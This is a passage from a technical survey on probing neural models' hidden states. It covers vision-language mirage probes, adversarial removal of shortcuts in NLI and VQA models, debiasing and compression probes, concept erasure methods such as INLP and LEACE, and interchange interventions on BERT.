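On VQA-RAD, the single-run probe beat the word classifier by 13 points for both models, so the states probably contain information about the label that the words don't. In some other comparisons the advantage was only 1 to 3 points, which could be noise, since each test set had at most 100 items. When the researchers trained on all the labeled responses instead of the pairs, the word classifier beat the single-run probe on every benchmark for both models.

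The difference probe's high scores are harder to interpret, because the label depends on how much the two responses differ. If the states without the image come from the response the model wrote without it, a refusal will produce a large difference and a near-copy a small one. The probe could then recover the label by detecting whether the two texts match. A word classifier could rule this out only if it were given both responses.

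The study found no sign of the label in the image encoder or the projection. No probe could have told the two members of a contrastive pair apart there, because they have the same image and therefore identical states.

*Mirage Probes* proposes two kinds of mirage. With "textual biases", the model answers from the question alone, and with "spurious images", it builds a false picture in its hidden states and answers as if it had seen it. The evidence is that the labels were easiest to recover on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help. Reading the question lowered Ovis's average log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on VQA-RAD but raised it by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. Both facts fit the proposal, but neither shows that the hidden states resemble those a real image produces. The study calls the distinction a hypothesis and notes that testing it would require intervening on the hidden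 states.

### Missing or poor visual information

Other work supports the view that the language model is often the weak point. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) studied how VLMs judge the slant of a textured surface. It probed the vision components of four VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B and PaliGemma-3B, and placed the failure where vision meets language. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *VLMs Need Words*. They argue that training teaches VLMs to turn images into words, so the models overlook details that correspond to no known word or concept. VELens can't test this because it searches only for evidence that has a name.

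But a language model can also damage visual information. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a VLM with a version trained further to control a robot. At each of the 36 layers, the researchers trained the same kind of probe to produce a depth map from the image tokens. The robot version did worse at every layer, and the gap was largest where the original model represented depth best. The probes had equal capacity and were tested on separate recordings, so neither memorization nor a stronger probe is likely to explain the difference.

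Information may also be present but hard to find among other details. *SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on images with hidden content that a person can see by stepping back. The models missed this content at full size but recognized it when the researchers shrank the image. In one example, they recognized it from 6 or 10 consecutive image tokens but not from 666. *SemVink* attributes this to redundant detail in the representation. A better encoder or better selection among the tokens might help, but the result doesn't show which.

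Poor answers alone don't show whether a model encodes the information it needs from the image, either. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), VLMs had to judge which of two objects was nearer from a single cue, such as relative size. Their average accuracy was at most 54 percent, where chance is 50, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 did no better than the rest. The low accuracy could come from missing depth information, from failure to use it, or from the bias toward "near" or "far" that the study also found.

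*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders, including those of current models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. For comparison, the researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. They take scores close to the shuffled-answer scores as a sign that their probes recovered little, not as proof that the information is absent. That caution is sensible because they averaged the features before probing, as Chandhok and colleagues did.

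A VLM can also answer correctly despite a weak image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the self-attention in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. They found that CLIP's features already contain semantic information that the language model can read, and they argue that the language model can make up for some of what the features lack.

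### Pictures described in words

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, report that models form poor visual representations from text, but not from images. They wrote short programs that draw the lines of rectangles and trapeziums in random order. A model received either the program or the finished picture and had to count each kind of shape. They compared Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral with the text-only language models they were built from.

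Both VLMs did well when given the picture, but when given the program they did about as badly as their text-only counterparts, even with worked examples and when allowed to reason. Linear probes recovered the number of shapes from the states for the program about equally well in both kinds of model, and better than in an untrained network. Another probe measured how well these states could be matched with DINOv2's vectors for the finished pictures, and again the VLMs had no advantage.

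This shows that learning to answer questions about images did not help these two VLMs represent a described scene visually. It isn't evidence that VLMs lack information about the images they receive, since these two used the pictures successfully. LLaVA, however, got only 6 percent right with the picture, and Singh and colleagues left it out of the probing experiments.

They then gave a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the program and trained it to reproduce the states that the original computed from the picture. They used only the states at the position where the answer would start, and neither model received a question or a count. The copy became better at counting shapes from programs, including programs with up to eight shapes, although its training programs had at most four. The state at that position must therefore have encoded something useful about the shapes, even without a question about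 them.

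## Training a shortcut out of a representation, then probing for it

Several groups have tried to train shortcuts out of the representations of NLI and VQA models, and some then used probes to check. The probes often still found the shortcut, and in some models it had become easier to find.

### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, called the adversary. In InferSent, the main classifier predicts the label from the premise vector *p* and the hypothesis vector *h*, while the adversary predicts it from *h* alone. Training improves both classifiers, but it changes the hypothesis encoder so that the adversary does worse. If *L*_main and *L*_adv are the two classifiers' losses and *η* is the step size, each step makes three updates:

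- **Main classifier:** *θ*_c ← *θ*_c − *η* ∂*L*_main/∂*θ*_c
- **Adversary:** *θ*_a ← *θ*_a − *η* ∂*L*_adv/∂*θ*_a
- **Hypothesis encoder:** *θ*_h ← *θ*_h − *η* (∂*L*_main/∂*θ*_h − *λ* ∂*L*_adv/∂*θ*_h)

The minus sign in front of *λ* comes from a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) defines this layer as a function that leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −*λ* in the backward pass. Suppose one dimension of *h* is high whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and the adversary uses it to predict contradiction. For the dog example, raising that dimension would lower the adversary's loss, so the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to lower it.

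An adversary can fail to predict the label even though the shortcut is still in the representation. The encoder is trained only against this one classifier with its current weights, and it can make the classifier fail by moving the information to dimensions that the classifier doesn't use. The reversed gradient also doesn't stop when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. If there were two labels and the adversary got every item wrong, *h* would still determine the label perfectly, because reversing the adversary's answers would make them all correct.

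### A new classifier on the frozen encoder

Belinkov and colleagues therefore tested the encoder with a classifier that had not been used to train it. They first trained InferSent on SNLI with an adversary, which did poorly during training, as intended. The full model's test accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.22 to 83.56 percent. They then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on *h*. The new classifier did nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, which scores about 69 percent.

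A classifier trained on a random encoder's hypothesis vectors scored 63.26 percent, compared with 34.28 percent for the majority baseline, so more than four fifths of the hypothesis-only model's gain over that baseline can be achieved without training the encoder. That gain again probably comes from the pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed during adversarial training. Belinkov and colleagues suggest also applying adversarial training to the word vectors in future work.

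Their other method replaces the premise in a fraction of the training pairs with one from a random item but keeps the old label. The new premise carries no information about that label, so any success on these pairs has to come from the hypothesis. On these pairs, the main classifier also serves as the adversary. It learns to predict the old label, while the reversed gradient changes the hypothesis encoder to make this harder.

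Swapping removed more of the shortcut. With strong settings, a new classifier on the frozen encoder did worse than one on the random encoder. But test accuracy fell to 78.30 percent in the version that did best on the validation set. This may be partly because two unrelated sentences are usually neutral, so a neutral pair often stays neutral after the swap and the method then penalizes a correct answer.

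More worryingly, accuracy fell from 68.02 to 55.60 percent on the "hard" SNLI items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A model that had lost only the shortcut should do at least as well on these items as before. Either they still contain other shortcuts, or the training also removed parts of the hypothesis's meaning that the model needed. Belinkov and colleagues think the training removed mostly shortcuts. Their evidence is that one version of the swapping method predicted contradiction 43 to 88 percent less often for hypotheses with give-away words such as "sleeping" and "nobody".

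That evidence is hard to interpret. Every hypothesis with "nobody" in their data is a contradiction, yet they report that the unmodified InferSent predicts contradiction for only 42 percent of them. If so, it is wrong on the other 58 percent, although it is right on 84 percent of the test set, so the figures may measure something else. And if most hypotheses with these words are contradictions, a model that predicts contradiction less often will make more errors on them.

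### Several adversaries at once

One adversary may leave too many places for the shortcut to survive. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained InferSent against up to 20 adversaries. The encoder minimizes

(1 − *λ*) *L*_main − (*λ*/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* *L*_adv,*i*

where *n* is the number of adversaries. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on its hypothesis vectors and reported the highest accuracy among them. The table gives this figure in percent for vectors of different sizes.

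| Dimensions of the vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 10 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 57 | 53 |

Without an adversary, vectors of every size encode the shortcut about equally well. A single adversary removes much of it from the smallest vectors but little from the largest, the size Belinkov and colleagues used. With 2,048 dimensions, a separate classifier that trained alongside the adversary without affecting the encoder reached 58 percent by the end of training. The shortcut was therefore recoverable even before the encoder was frozen, and the encoder had adapted to its own adversary rather than to classifiers in general.

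Increasing *λ* to 0.9 or more with a single adversary removed more of the shortcut, but the full model's accuracy fell sharply. With 20 adversaries, accuracy held up even at the largest values of *λ*.

Stacey and colleagues argue that if a classifier can't relearn the shortcut from a representation, a model that applies the same kind of classifier to that representation can't be using the shortcut. The argument is sound, but their results don't fully meet its condition, because even the lowest score in the table, 42 percent, is above the majority baseline. The condition also fails for more powerful classifiers. When the adversaries were linear, a small non-linear network recovered the label for 66 percent of items from both the 512- and the 2,048-dimensional vectors, as high as linear classifiers scored without adversarial training. Non-linear adversaries lowered the network's score only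 to 60 and 62 percent.

Removing more of the shortcut might still help a model on other datasets, where the same cues don't predict the label. Stacey and colleagues tested their SNLI models on SNLI itself, its hard items and 11 other test sets. Average accuracy was 1.6 points higher with one adversary than with ordinary training, and 2.5 points higher with several. In a separate comparison over ten random seeds, models trained with 20 adversaries gained a statistically significant 1.6 points on the hard items.

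Most of the average gain comes from two test sets, SPR and FN+, where accuracy with several adversaries rose by 13.5 and 12.2 points. The average gain on the other 11 is only 0.6 points. Even with the larger gains, accuracy was about 44 percent on SPR and 51 percent on FN+, below Poliak and colleagues' majority baselines of 65.4 and 57.5 percent. A model could make gains like these by changing how often it gives each label, without getting better at inference.

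Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, got a similarly small gain on hard items. They collected give-away phrases from SNLI, such as "dog" followed closely by "sleeping", which occurs with the label "contradiction" 97.5 percent of the time. Their hard items are those in which every such phrase points to a wrong label, and their easy items are those in which every one points to the right label.

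| Training method | All items (%) | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| Reweighted items, no adversary | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| Adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
| Adversary and reweighted items | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| Adversary and weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

Reweighting makes items without giveaway phrases count more in the main classifier's loss. Used alone, it helped more on the hard items than the adversary did. The last method narrowed the gap between easy and hard items from 38 to 11 points, mainly by making the model worse on the easy items.

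### Question-only adversaries in VQA

In VQA, the adversary receives only the question vector. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, added one to existing models. They recognized that some expectations from the question are reasonable. For "What color is the sky?", a model may well favor "blue" before seeing the image, but it should become more certain once it has seen it. They therefore added a term for the difference in entropy between the two answers, so that the question encoder minimizes

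*L*_VQA − *λ*_Q *L*_Q − *λ*_H [*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *I*)]

Here *L*_Q is the adversary's loss, *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty in the adversary's answer and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *I*) is the uncertainty in the full model's answer. The last term rewards question vectors that give high uncertainty in the adversary's answer but low uncertainty in the full model's.

The method was tested on VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between the training and test sets. On VQA-CP v1, the accuracy of an attention model called SAN rose from 26.88 to 28.02 percent with the adversary alone, to 27.83 percent with the entropy term alone, and to 43.43 percent with both. Almost all of the gain from using both came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.34 to 74.16 percent. A stronger model, UpDn, gained only 1.4 points on VQA-CP v2. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but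 fell by more than 10 points on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that the question-only classifier scored 13.85 percent on the training set, compared with 24.84 percent for one trained on ordinary SAN vectors. They present this as evidence that their question vectors contained less of the shortcut. However, the 13.85 percent appears to be the adversary's own score, which was poor evidence in the NLI experiments.

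Grand and Belinkov applied a question-only adversary to Pythia, the model that won the 2018 VQA Challenge. The table gives its accuracy on VQA-CP v1 in percent. The researchers held out a random tenth of the training questions as the in-domain questions, so their common answers are the same as in training.

| Questions | Test set, ordinary | Test set, adversary | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, adversary |
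|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.87 | 45.69 | 65.79 | 46.94 |
| Yes/no | 42.58 | 77.64 | 86.98 | 65.32 |
| Number | 14.16 | 13.21 | 40.06 | 32.95 |
| Other | 42.71 | 26.97 | 56.41 | 37.22 |

The overall gain on the test set comes entirely from yes/no questions, and in-domain accuracy falls on every question type. Because VQA-CP has no validation set, Grand and Belinkov followed earlier work and chose the best settings by their test scores, which probably inflates the gain somewhat. On VQA-CP v2, the adversary helped only when they introduced it gradually, after the question encoder had trained normally for 2,000 steps.

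They interpret the score of 77.64 percent as a sign that the model has partly learned to answer yes/no questions without relying on the most common answers. The in-domain results suggest another explanation. A model that had learned to check the image should do about equally well on both sets of yes/no questions, but this one scored 12 points lower in-domain. In training, the answer to about 90 percent of questions beginning "Is there a" is "no", and the split reverses this in the test set. The adversary raised accuracy on these questions from 16.75 to 93.41 percent. If the training had removed the information that distinguishes "Is there a" from other yes/no openings, the model might answer "yes" to most of these questions, which would give it a high score on the test set and a low one in-domain.

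The model's other errors also suggest that it had lost information about the question. Asked "What animal is pictured?", it answered "beach" for one image and "wedding" for another. Its accuracy on questions beginning "What color is the" fell from 47.71 to 21.36 percent. It was also worse at using reasonable expectations, such as mustard being yellow, and a conspicuous color elsewhere in the image could mislead it. Grand and Belinkov conclude that the adversary leads models to rely on the image at the expense of the question. A model with this problem would do well on a test of whether it uses the image, even while failing to use the question.

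### Discouraging the shortcut in the answer

Another family of methods discourages the model from learning to answer with the shortcut, but doesn't act directly on the representation. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train a bias-only model, which is given just the hypothesis or a few features such as word overlap. They use its predictions to give less weight to the items it gets right when training the main model.

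One version, the debiased focal loss, is

−(1 − *p*_b)^γ log *p*_m

where *p*_b and *p*_m are the probabilities that the bias-only and main models give the correct label. Suppose γ = 2 and the bias-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.88 for the dog example. The item's weight is then 0.12², or about 0.014. An item whose correct label gets a probability of only 0.10 has a weight of 0.81, so it counts 56 times as much. Another version, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and trains on the rescaled product. If the bias-only model already gives the right label 0.88, the loss is low even when the main model is only guessing, and the main model learns little from the item. According to *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), such methods greatly improve performance on data where the shortcut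 fails, but it is slow and expensive to identify every shortcut by hand.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether debiasing also removes the shortcut from BERT's states. They trained linear probes to detect whether the hypothesis contains a negative word, whether all its words occur in the premise, and whether it is a subsequence of the premise. They reported description length as compression, the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without the states divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

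The table gives results for some of their MultiNLI models. The accuracy figures are for the HANS pairs of each kind that aren't entailments.

| Model | Word overlap, compression | Word overlap, HANS (%) | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
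| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Focal loss, very small BERT as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

All eight debiased MultiNLI models did better on HANS than the ordinary model and had higher compression for both properties. The probing set for word overlap has 18,542 training items, split evenly between the two classes. Sending their labels takes about 5,800 bits with the ordinary model's states and about 3,800 with those of the last model in the table.

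Two of the seven debiased models on SNLI don't fit the pattern. Their compression for word overlap was 4.1 and 4.2, lower than the ordinary model's 4.6, yet they still did better on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also found a positive correlation between improvement on difficult test sets and increase in compression in six of seven cases, but each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The rise in compression as they increased γ from 1 to 4 within a single method is more convincing. The increase also seems specific to the shortcut, because debiasing hardly changed the compression of most of the linguistic properties in Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks.

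Belinkov's and Stacey's probes predict a label such as "contradiction" from *h*, so they detect any cue in the hypothesis that is associated with that label. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe detects only a particular feature, such as word overlap, which is a fact about the two sentences whether or not the model associates it with entailment. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) cites an analysis finding that debiased models "actually encode more biases in their inner representations". A safer conclusion is that certain features are easier to extract from some debiased models' representations.

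### Encoding a shortcut in order to discount it

A model may need to represent a feature to avoid being misled by it. Most MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis are entailments, and debiased training gives more weight to the exceptions. A model could get these exceptions right by detecting that the words overlap and then relying more on who did what to whom. This would make overlap easier to extract while making the answers less dependent on it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier extraction is "not necessarily a bad trait", but their probes can't show whether the models work this way. Testing this would require changing the encoded feature and checking whether the answer changes.

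The words that give away the label also carry the hypothesis's meaning. If a classifier can recover the word "sleeping" from *h*, it can beat chance, because most SNLI hypotheses with that word are contradictions. For every possible classifier to stay at chance, *h* would have to leave the label probabilities unchanged:

*P*(*y* | *h*) = *P*(*y*)

As long as the labels for "sleeping" are so uneven, any vector that identifies the word will allow better-than-chance prediction from the hypothesis alone. But the model needs that information in *h* to compare a hypothesis about a sleeping dog with a premise in which the dog is running. Chance accuracy from the hypothesis is therefore the wrong goal on SNLI for an encoder that handles the sentences separately. This may be why swapping premises, which lowered the hypothesis-only score most, also hurt performance on the hard items so much.

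*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. In a review that says "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant, since replacing it wouldn't change the sentiment. A negation word in an NLI hypothesis is necessary, because the label can't be determined without it. The study found that removing necessary features from a representation significantly hurts performance, and that balancing the data didn't make the model perform equally well with and without them.

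In principle, changing the training data so that words no longer predict labels would avoid the conflict. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted training data to reduce thousands of such correlations. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of the corresponding biases. The bias became worse for two-word phrases, so removing a correlation for single words evidently doesn't remove it for their combinations.

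### Later models

The NLI and VQA experiments described here used LSTMs, other models of that period and BERT, so their results may not carry over to current language models. Work in this area has continued on BERT-style models. For example, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses compression to measure how four debiasing methods affect the encoding of gender in BERT and RoBERTa.

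Retraining a large vision-language model's encoder against an adversary takes a lot of compute, and recent methods often alter the embeddings of a frozen model instead. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) points out that most of these methods need a person or a language model to name the shortcut first. Researchers have also tested them almost exclusively on benchmarks with a single shortcut. Such benchmarks don't show whether a model that stops using one shortcut will start relying on another.

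## Changing the hidden states and watching the answer

To test whether a model uses what its hidden states encode, researchers change the states, mainly in two ways. Erasure alters a state so that a specified kind of probe can no longer recover a property from it. An interchange intervention copies a state from a run on one input into a run on another. After either change, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the researchers record whether the answer changes.

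### Removing a direction

A linear probe for tense computes a weighted sum of the entries of a state and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction, and the probe uses only the part of the state that lies along it. If *w* is this direction, scaled to length one, then

*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*) *w*

is the state without that part. Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (5, 0). Then *w* · *x* is 3, the part along *w* is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4). The probe's sum for the new state is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Every other state also gets a sum of zero after the same change, so this probe can no longer tell past from present.

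A new probe may still recover the tense from another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out*, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier, remove the directions it uses, and train another on what remains, until no classifier beats the majority baseline.

They tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first and scored 49.3 percent after 35 rounds of INLP. A small non-linear network still scored 85.0 percent. INLP had therefore removed only the gender information that a linear classifier can use. The later layers of a neural network are not linear, so they might still be able to use what remains.

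### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which properties BERT uses to predict words. They used INLP to erase a property from BERT's last layer, passed the altered states to its output layer and measured how far accuracy fell.

For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for words that BERT could see in its input. With no directions removed, BERT predicted about 94 percent of these words correctly.

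| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
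| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's output layer uses them or something closely tied to them. Erasing phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe recovered them well. This agrees with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that models encode properties they don't need. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

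The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. INLP removed 738 directions from states with only 768 dimensions, and the control removed as many random directions, so almost nothing was left in either condition. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, accuracy fell to 4.7 percent in both conditions.

A second control tests whether erasure removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, so the missing property could account for the lost accuracy. For grammatical relations, it rose only to 73.8 percent, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information. Retraining without any erasure also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so retraining itself makes full recovery slightly easier to reach.

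### Erasing with fewer directions

*LEACE* (2023) derives least-squares concept erasure, a method that changes the states as little as possible. The method rests on a proof that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average state. For the usual loss functions, this means its loss can't be lower than if every state were replaced by its class average. If those averages are identical, the classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

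The method therefore makes the averages equal:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the states. *W* rescales the states so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *P* keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For example, suppose that no rescaling is needed and that the average state is (4, 1) for the past tense and (1, −3) for the present tense. Their difference, (3, 4), points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the tenses are equally common, *μ* is (2.5, −1), and removing each state's deviation from *μ* along that direction moves both class averages to *μ*. Removing one direction is enough for two classes, while 18 classes need no more than 17.

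*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on class averages hid the targeted information from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and disturbed the other relations between word vectors less.

A non-linear probe can separate two groups of states even when their averages are equal, for example if past-tense states lie at both ends of a line and present-tense states lie in the middle. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the main task. For example, states for hypotheses with and without a negative word could have the same average over all NLI items but different averages among the contradictions. A linear probe trained only on contradictions could still detect the negation.

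When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left a linear classifier above the majority baseline. The paper's new method removed 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with the new method, which did little damage before layer 8. The conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech therefore depended on the erasure method.

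Even the more careful result doesn't rule out a role for parts of speech in the early layers, because after erasure at layer 3, later layers could recompute a word's part of speech from its identity and context. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in order, fitting each erasure to the states produced by the previous ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect.

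Pythia 6.9B, another language model, went from 0.64 to 3.57 bits. Guessing each token by its overall frequency would give 2.66 bits, so the scrubbed model did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that. The scrubbing probably removed other information too, or produced states that the later layers couldn't process normally.

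### Erasure in a natural language inference task

Parts of speech are an awkward test of erasure because nobody knows how much BERT should rely on them. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used an NLI dataset in which each hypothesis is the premise with one noun phrase replaced. The correct label depends on exactly two properties. The first is the lexical relation between the two phrases, meaning whether the new one is more general, more specific or unrelated. The second, which linguists call monotonicity, is whether the context preserves or reverses this relation. For example, *A dog is running* entails *An animal is running*, but when *not* is added to both sentences, the entailment goes from "animal" to "dog".

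The researchers applied INLP to the classifier's input, the final state at the front marker. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and on a dataset that teaches monotonicity. The model scored 79.8 percent before erasure.

| Property erased | Probe before (%) | Probe after (%) | Change in NLI accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
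| Monotonicity | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| The correct NLI label | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

Amnesic probing must have missed something in this model. Its logic implies that the model uses neither property, but also that the model hardly uses the correct label, which is what it is meant to predict.

Rozanova and colleagues point out that with two or three classes, INLP removes few directions from a hidden state of about a thousand dimensions, and the rest may contain the same information in other forms. Removing a few random directions never affected accuracy either, so comparing against this control couldn't show whether the model uses a property.

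Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe would have found any linear copy of the label. The paper describes the model's final classifier as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classifier has a hidden layer with a non-linear function, so this classifier may have used information that INLP can't erase. The method does sometimes work, since a different RoBERTa model lost 16.5 points when the label was erased.

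They then did the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes had found, and called this mnestic probing. In the numerical example, this keeps (1.8, 2.4) and discards (3.2, −2.4). They added the directions back one at a time and measured NLI accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose sharply at once with the directions for the correct label or for both properties together, and nearly as fast with the directions for the lexical relation. It rose no faster with the directions for monotonicity than one would expect from adding almost any directions.

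Amnesic probing tests whether the model needs the erased directions, and mnestic probing tests whether those directions are enough on their own. A model with several copies of a property may not need any particular one, so keeping a copy can be more informative than deleting it. In the random controls, keeping as few as three directions sometimes gave the model its full accuracy and sometimes far less, so a single random draw is a poor comparison. The directions found for the lexical relation may also carry correlated information about the label. That could explain part of the rise, since the lexical relation alone often doesn't determine the label.

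### Swapping states between two runs

Erasure tests whether removing information from the hidden states makes the model's answers worse. An interchange intervention replaces a hidden state with one from another input, so it can test a more specific prediction about how the answer should change.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it computes the sum of the first two at location *L* and then adds the third. Given (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. We then run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the state at *L* into the run on (1, 2, 3), and let that run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the state at *L* made no difference, and 15 would suggest that *L* already contained the full sum. The hypothesis holds if the output matches the prediction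 for every pair of inputs.

An earlier study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied this to negation. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, and 1,202 of the pairs contain "not". For example, *The three children are not holding plants* entails *The three children are not holding flowers*, while the reverse pair is neutral. A short algorithm gives every label correctly:

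1. Find which of the two nouns is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse this relation.
3. Return the result as the label.

BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4 percent on the pairs without "not" and 2.2 percent on those with it, as expected if it skipped the second step. SNLI provides little training in this step, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. After fine-tuning on negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0 percent on negated pairs with other nouns, so it could reverse relations between nouns it had not seen negated in fine-tuning.

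To find out whether BERT computes the relation between the nouns as a separate step, Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations: the hidden states at the two nouns and the front marker in each of 12 layers. Probes recovered the relation from 34 of them, so probing couldn't identify where BERT uses it.

The interchange starts with a negated pair that has *trees* in the premise and *elms* in the hypothesis, which BERT labels "entailment". It then replaces the state at the hypothesis noun with the corresponding state from a pair that has *pugs* in the premise and *dogs* in the hypothesis. If that state encodes that the second noun is more general, and BERT uses this information, the label should switch to "neutral". A state from another pair in which the second noun is more specific should leave the label unchanged.

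After trying all 36 locations on random examples, they chose the hypothesis noun's state in layer 3 and performed about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then searched for sets of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The four largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

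A state that never affected the answer would also pass the test if all the examples had the same relation. The researchers ruled this out by checking that many of the swaps within each set changed the answer. The largest set contained only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, so BERT seems to handle certain groups of nouns in the predicted way.

The four sets contain at most 245 examples, or about 9 percent of the dataset. This is good evidence that BERT sometimes follows the algorithm, but not that it usually does. The researchers point out that BERT may follow it for other examples at other locations. Their search also wasn't guaranteed to find the largest sets.

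The 2021 study used harder sentences with several quantifiers, such as *every baker eats no bread* and *no angry baker eats no bread*. The algorithm for these sentences is a tree that works out the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. BERT scored 88.5 percent on the test set and an LSTM 46.3 percent, although both had fitted the training data almost perfectly. Using interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues found that BERT partly followed the tree and the LSTM didn't. They had also trained both models to predict the relations between matching phrases, which may have led BERT to compute them. But the LSTM had the same training, so that training alone doesn't explain the difference.

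### Edited images that the answer ignores

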